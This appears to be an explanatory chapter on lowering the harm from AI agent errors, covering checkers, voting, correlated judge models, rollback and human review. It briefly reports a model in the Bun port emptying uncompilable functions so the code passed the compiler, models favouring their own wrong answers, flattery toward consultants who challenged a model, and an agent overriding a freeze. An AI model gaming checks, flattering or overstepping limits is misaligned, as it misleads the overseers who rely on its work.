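Suppose an agent takes $n$ actions and chooses wrongly on a share $e$ of them. Checks miss a share $m$ of the wrong choices, and each one they miss costs $L$ on average. The expected loss is

$$n\,e\,m\,L$$

Better reasoning and better information lower $e$, the rate at which the agent errs. Checkers and reviewers lower $m$. Permissions and backups lower $L$, which makes errors less harmful but no less frequent. Halving any of the three reduces the average loss equally, but the choice among them matters for a mistake like the one on db-2. If the agent is sure that old_logs is junk and a second model agrees, the second model doesn't catch the mistake, but a backup of the folder still limits the loss.

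### Reasoning before acting

Reasoning training teaches a model to write out intermediate steps, each simple enough to get right. The gains can be very large, as in the running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues, where models that could reason first added up far longer lists. (The models and the format also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison.)

Reasoning helps less when the model lacks a fact. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models 950 difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with follow-ups. Reasoning reduced the share of unsupported claims, but more reasoning effort didn't always reduce it further. Reasoning training can also make a model less likely to abstain, as AbstentionBench found, unless the grading rewards abstention. And when a well-known problem has been altered, reasoning doesn't reliably stop a model from giving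 the answer to the original.

### Looking things up

Retrieval can lower the error rate by supplying missing facts. In Fan and colleagues' test, about 60% of the checkable claims that Claude Opus 4.5 made without web search lacked support. With web search, the figure fell to about 30%, the best result in the study. That is a substantial reduction, but these rates don't apply to ordinary use because the questions were hard by design and another model did the judging.

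In many of the remaining errors, the model cites a real source for something the source doesn't contain. For example, one model cited a real paper for the claim that the SimpleQA benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would have missed this mistake. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval by agents, adds that a passage can be on the right topic without containing the answer, that documents can conflict, and that an agent may base its next search on a false claim from the previous search. The survey cites hallucination rates of up to 33% for legal research tools that use retrieval.

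In operations, a fresh look at the system is often worth more than a document. Take again the servers that give the agent the same context, where it would be wrong 5% of the time if it always deleted the folder. Suppose that it first checks when the newest file changed, and finds a recent change on 98% of the servers where the database uses the folder and on 2% of the others. If it deletes only when nothing has changed recently, it deletes wrongly on

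$$0.05\times0.02=0.001$$

or 0.1% of servers. It also leaves junk alone on 1.9% of them. The numbers are invented, but they show how one command can reduce harmful errors fiftyfold without any improvement in the model. The remaining risk is that the check misses a folder the database rarely writes to, or that something changes between the check and the deletion. The agent also has to make the check, which it failed to do in the original example.

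### Running code instead of estimating

An agent that writes a program for a task only has to get the program right, because the program carries out every step exactly. In Lawsen's small test, models used this method to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle whose solution was too long for them to write out.

A calculator would have prevented about half of the agent's mathematical errors, according to a rough estimate based on the arithmetic experiments by Qiao and colleagues. Those errors were miscalculations. The rest occurred because the agent chose the wrong operation, which a calculator would not have corrected.

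Code also makes some errors more damaging. A script written to delete every folder with "old" in its name will do exactly that on 500 servers in a few seconds, even if some of those folders are still needed.

### A million steps without an error

Sampling the same step several times and voting on the answer removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each model call a single move to make and only the information needed for that move, which kept earlier mistakes out of the context. For each move, they sampled answers until one had $k$ more votes than any other, and discarded answers that showed signs of an error, such as a broken format. Small models without reasoning training completed the whole task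 this way.

If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with one wrong answer, it wins the vote with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

At $p=0.99$, making one attempt at each move would almost certainly lead to an error within a few hundred moves. Requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves, and a lead of four raises that to about 99%.

The method works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If $p$ is 0.4 and a single wrong answer has the other 0.6, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of a right answer from 40% to about 16%. The experiment also used a task that people already knew how to divide into tiny steps, each with one right answer that depended only on the position of the disks. Meyerson and colleagues point out that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. They chose it to test long execution,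 and the experiment shows that a persistent error rate need not prevent a system from completing long tasks.

### The model proposes and a checker decides

Voting asks the same model again. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues instead assign the decision to something else. In their design, which *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) sets out, the work proceeds like this:

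1. The language model proposes a plan. It may also translate the plan into a formal notation that other programs can read.
2. External critics test the plan against the rules of the task, for example that no step uses something an earlier step removed.
3. If a critic finds a fault, the harness returns the fault to the model, which proposes another plan.
4. The system carries out a plan only after the critics have accepted it, and reports failure if it runs out of attempts.

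A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong plan. With a sound checker, a proposer that is usually wrong is still useful. If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. In the other 3% of cases the system returns no plan, which is much better than a wrong plan.

An unsound checker provides far less protection. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, cites a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. Read these as the shares of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. If the proposer is right 30% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right is

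$$\frac{0.3\times0.838}{0.3\times0.838+0.7\times0.336}\approx0.52$$

So nearly half the answers that pass would be wrong. If the proposer were right 90% of the time, about 4% would be wrong. A weak checker therefore helps least when the proposer is often wrong.

Kambhampati's guarantee covers only what the checker tests. A checker can confirm that a month's debits equal its credits, but not that each payment is in the right category. One that tests free disk space would approve deleting old_logs. A better one could test whether any running program has the files open, which would catch many bad deletions, but it couldn't detect whether a lawyer had asked the company to keep the files.

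*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) concedes that sound verifiers aren't feasible to write for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, and that this makes it easy to mistake a language model for as good a critic as any. The two papers also argue that models cannot plan or check plans on their own. The design doesn't depend on that claim, because a sound checker is useful with any proposer that sometimes makes mistakes.

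### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Software with a good test suite comes close to the ideal case. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, has over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he supervised its translation from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, using an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The work took 11 days in May, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner has an interest in the result because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

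Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Rust's compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which the copies worked through as a list. Finally, the code had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks on each platform. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

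The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) considers this crucial because the tests could act as a conformance suite, which any version of the program has to pass.

One early mistake shows why the type of checker matters. When Claude was told to get the code to compile, it emptied the functions that wouldn't compile. This made the code compile without doing the job. Sumner noticed and added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

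The finished port had 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, Claude had copied a temporary value of 64 where the original program used 2,048. This lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the limit. In another, a necessary instruction was inside a debugging check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the program failed only after release. These errors had passed the compiler, two reviewers and the whole test suite.

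Andrew Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the same tests had missed many bugs in the Zig version, and asks why anyone should trust them to check a million lines that no person has reviewed. Kelley created Zig and is angry with Sumner, but his argument is sound as far as it goes. Passing the tests shows only that the new program behaves like the old one in the cases they cover. Sumner's best answer is that Rust's compiler rejects several kinds of memory error that the tests had missed, although about 4% of the new code is in blocks where the compiler relaxes some of those checks. He also read much of the code himself. Claude Code has run on the port since June, and Willison reports that a stable release followed.

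The case shows that a current model can do a great deal of work when mistakes do little harm and are easy to detect. It doesn't isolate the effect of the tests, because nobody ran the same project without them, and we can infer little from it about work without tests. Claude could use the old program to answer nearly every question about what the new one should do, and could fail thousands of times before any user ran the result. A refund agent deciding a new case has no earlier version of that decision to copy. Willison quotes the technologist Paul Dix, who thinks people shouldn't dismiss the port for having a reference to compare against, since they can build verification systems for other projects too. That is true for a lot of software, but a verification system for customer disputes is much harder to build.

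### Do different models miss the same errors?

Where no program can check the work, companies often ask another model. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors miss 1% together if they are independent, because $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. If they miss exactly the same errors, they miss 10% together and the second checker is useless. With a miss rate of $m$ and a correlation of $\phi$ between their misses, the share that both miss is

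$$m^2+\phi\,m(1-m)$$

Several studies give an idea of how large $\phi$ might be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that $k$ such judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

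which comes to about 2.2 for these nine. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have done this less than once. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, reports correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Put into the formula, these correlations give:

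| Relation between two checkers that each miss 10% | Correlation | Share both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different families, *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Average pair, Kohli | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Same family, *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 10.0% |

On these figures, a second model roughly halves the number of missed errors, whereas simple multiplication would give a tenfold reduction. The correlations come from other tasks, so the middle rows are only illustrations.

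Kohli's result may overstate the problem for tasks with clear answers. He treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" could be reasonable readings. *SynthAVE*'s panel also beat every one of its members. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found shared errors on multiple-choice questions with definite answers too. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models won't necessarily make better pairs.

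*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) seems to find the opposite. Three recent models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, shared on average only 16% of their errors when they checked research tasks and 21% when they checked programming tasks. These percentages are hard to interpret without the models' error rates. If they measure the errors two models share as a proportion of all the errors at least one of them makes, two models that err independently would overlap by about 5% if each erred on 10% of items, and by about 18% if each erred on 30%. An overlap of 16% could therefore be about three times what chance would produce, or slightly less than chance would produce.

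Models are especially poor at catching their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models', with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. A model that accepts 20% of other models' errors would therefore accept between 37% and 68% of its own. The effect appeared even though all the judging took place in fresh conversations.

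A small experiment suggests that replacing one of two Claude reviews with a review by another company's model catches more errors in Claude's work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of them, while one review by Claude and one by the other model found 56.7%. The mixed pair didn't find significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song, the sole author, had to discard one set of runs because he couldn't confirm where the data came from.

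Planted errors may also be the wrong way to test a checker. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that one has to measure a checker on the generator's actual mistakes, because a checker can be excellent on random errors and still miss the ones it shares with the generator. A company can do this by saving its agent's past errors and counting how many a proposed checker would have caught. The best complement to a model is probably a check that works differently, such as a database query, whose result doesn't depend on a folder's name.

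### Making errors cheaper

Most operational practices long predate language models, because people make mistakes on live systems too. The table shows how these practices apply to the cleanup of db-2.

| Practice | On db-2 | Factor it lowers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Fixed software checks for open files before any cleanup | $e$ | Situations the designer didn't foresee |
| Preview | The harness lists the files and the date of the newest | $m$ | A reviewer who doesn't read it |
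| Least permission | The agent can move files but not delete them | $L$ | Damage it can do by moving files |
| Reversible action | The folder goes to another disk for a week | $L$ | Failures before anyone moves it back |
| Backup | An engineer restores the database from last night's copy | $L$ | The loss of today's changes |
| Staged release | The cleanup runs on one server before the other 499 | $L$ | Faults that appear only after the last stage |

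A program can restrict the model to a narrow task instead of relying on instructions alone. *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (Richard Kelley, 2024) borrows a design from robotics in which each small step reports success or failure, and a sequence stops as soon as one step fails. If the first step checks for open files, the model cannot skip that check.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a similar rule for permissions. It sorts repair actions by what it takes to recover from them. Software can safely repeat some actions and automatically reverse others, and some need a matching repair written in advance. The system blocks any action that can't be undone until an operator authorises it separately. That block would have protected Lemkin's database even if the agent had forgotten the freeze.

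*Cordon* (2026) holds an agent's file changes provisionally in a protected workspace, and in its tests it reversed them in about four milliseconds. The agent errs as often as before, but an error inside the workspace does almost no harm. Payments and emails take effect outside it, and trying to recover from those errors can cause new ones. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), an agent restored to an earlier state may write a slightly different request and send a payment again. Only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any way to roll back.

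Retrying has the same problem even without a restore. If an agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the payment may have gone through. If it did, a retry duplicates it (*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, 2026). *UndoBench* (2026) deliberately dropped such confirmations, and simple retrying duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

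The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. With keys, the recovery rate rose from 65% to 100% on a wire transfer and from 40% to 100% on a subscription renewal. Only three of the services in the test supported keys, so the average gain over all tasks was 11 percentage points, with a confidence interval that started at zero. For other services, the agent should check whether the payment exists before retrying.

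### When reviewers stop checking

A person who approves each action can catch errors that no program tests for. But an agent that asks before every command soon produces more requests than anyone can read carefully. At its peak, the Bun project generated about 1,300 lines of code a minute. Sumner read only part of it. He mostly supervised the process, checking that the copies of Claude reviewing the code caught real faults.

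Reviewers may also stop checking for errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports on a March 2026 paper about service workers who failed to check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. This is second-hand evidence about written content, so it doesn't give a miss rate for people who approve an agent's commands. Axios also describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes and the model responded with flattery and other persuasion. Another study found that AI-written medical notes often left out important details, such as how long a patient had had symptoms. Omissions are particularly hard to spot. For example, a reviewer who sees a request to "delete obsolete logs" can't tell from it that the agent never checked the dates.

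*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that users may have less reason to monitor an agent when they can reverse its actions. The factors in the expected loss therefore aren't independent. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of actions and reviewers miss 10% of the errors, so that one action in 1,000 does damage. If a new model cuts the error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, but the reviewers, who now almost never see a mistake, begin to miss 90% of the errors, damage falls only to 0.9 actions in 1,000.

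A company can limit this by asking for approval only when an action can't be undone, and by replacing the summary the agent gives the reviewer with facts that ordinary software has collected. It can also measure $m$ directly by slipping a few requests it knows are wrong into the queue, with their execution disabled, and counting how many the reviewers approve.
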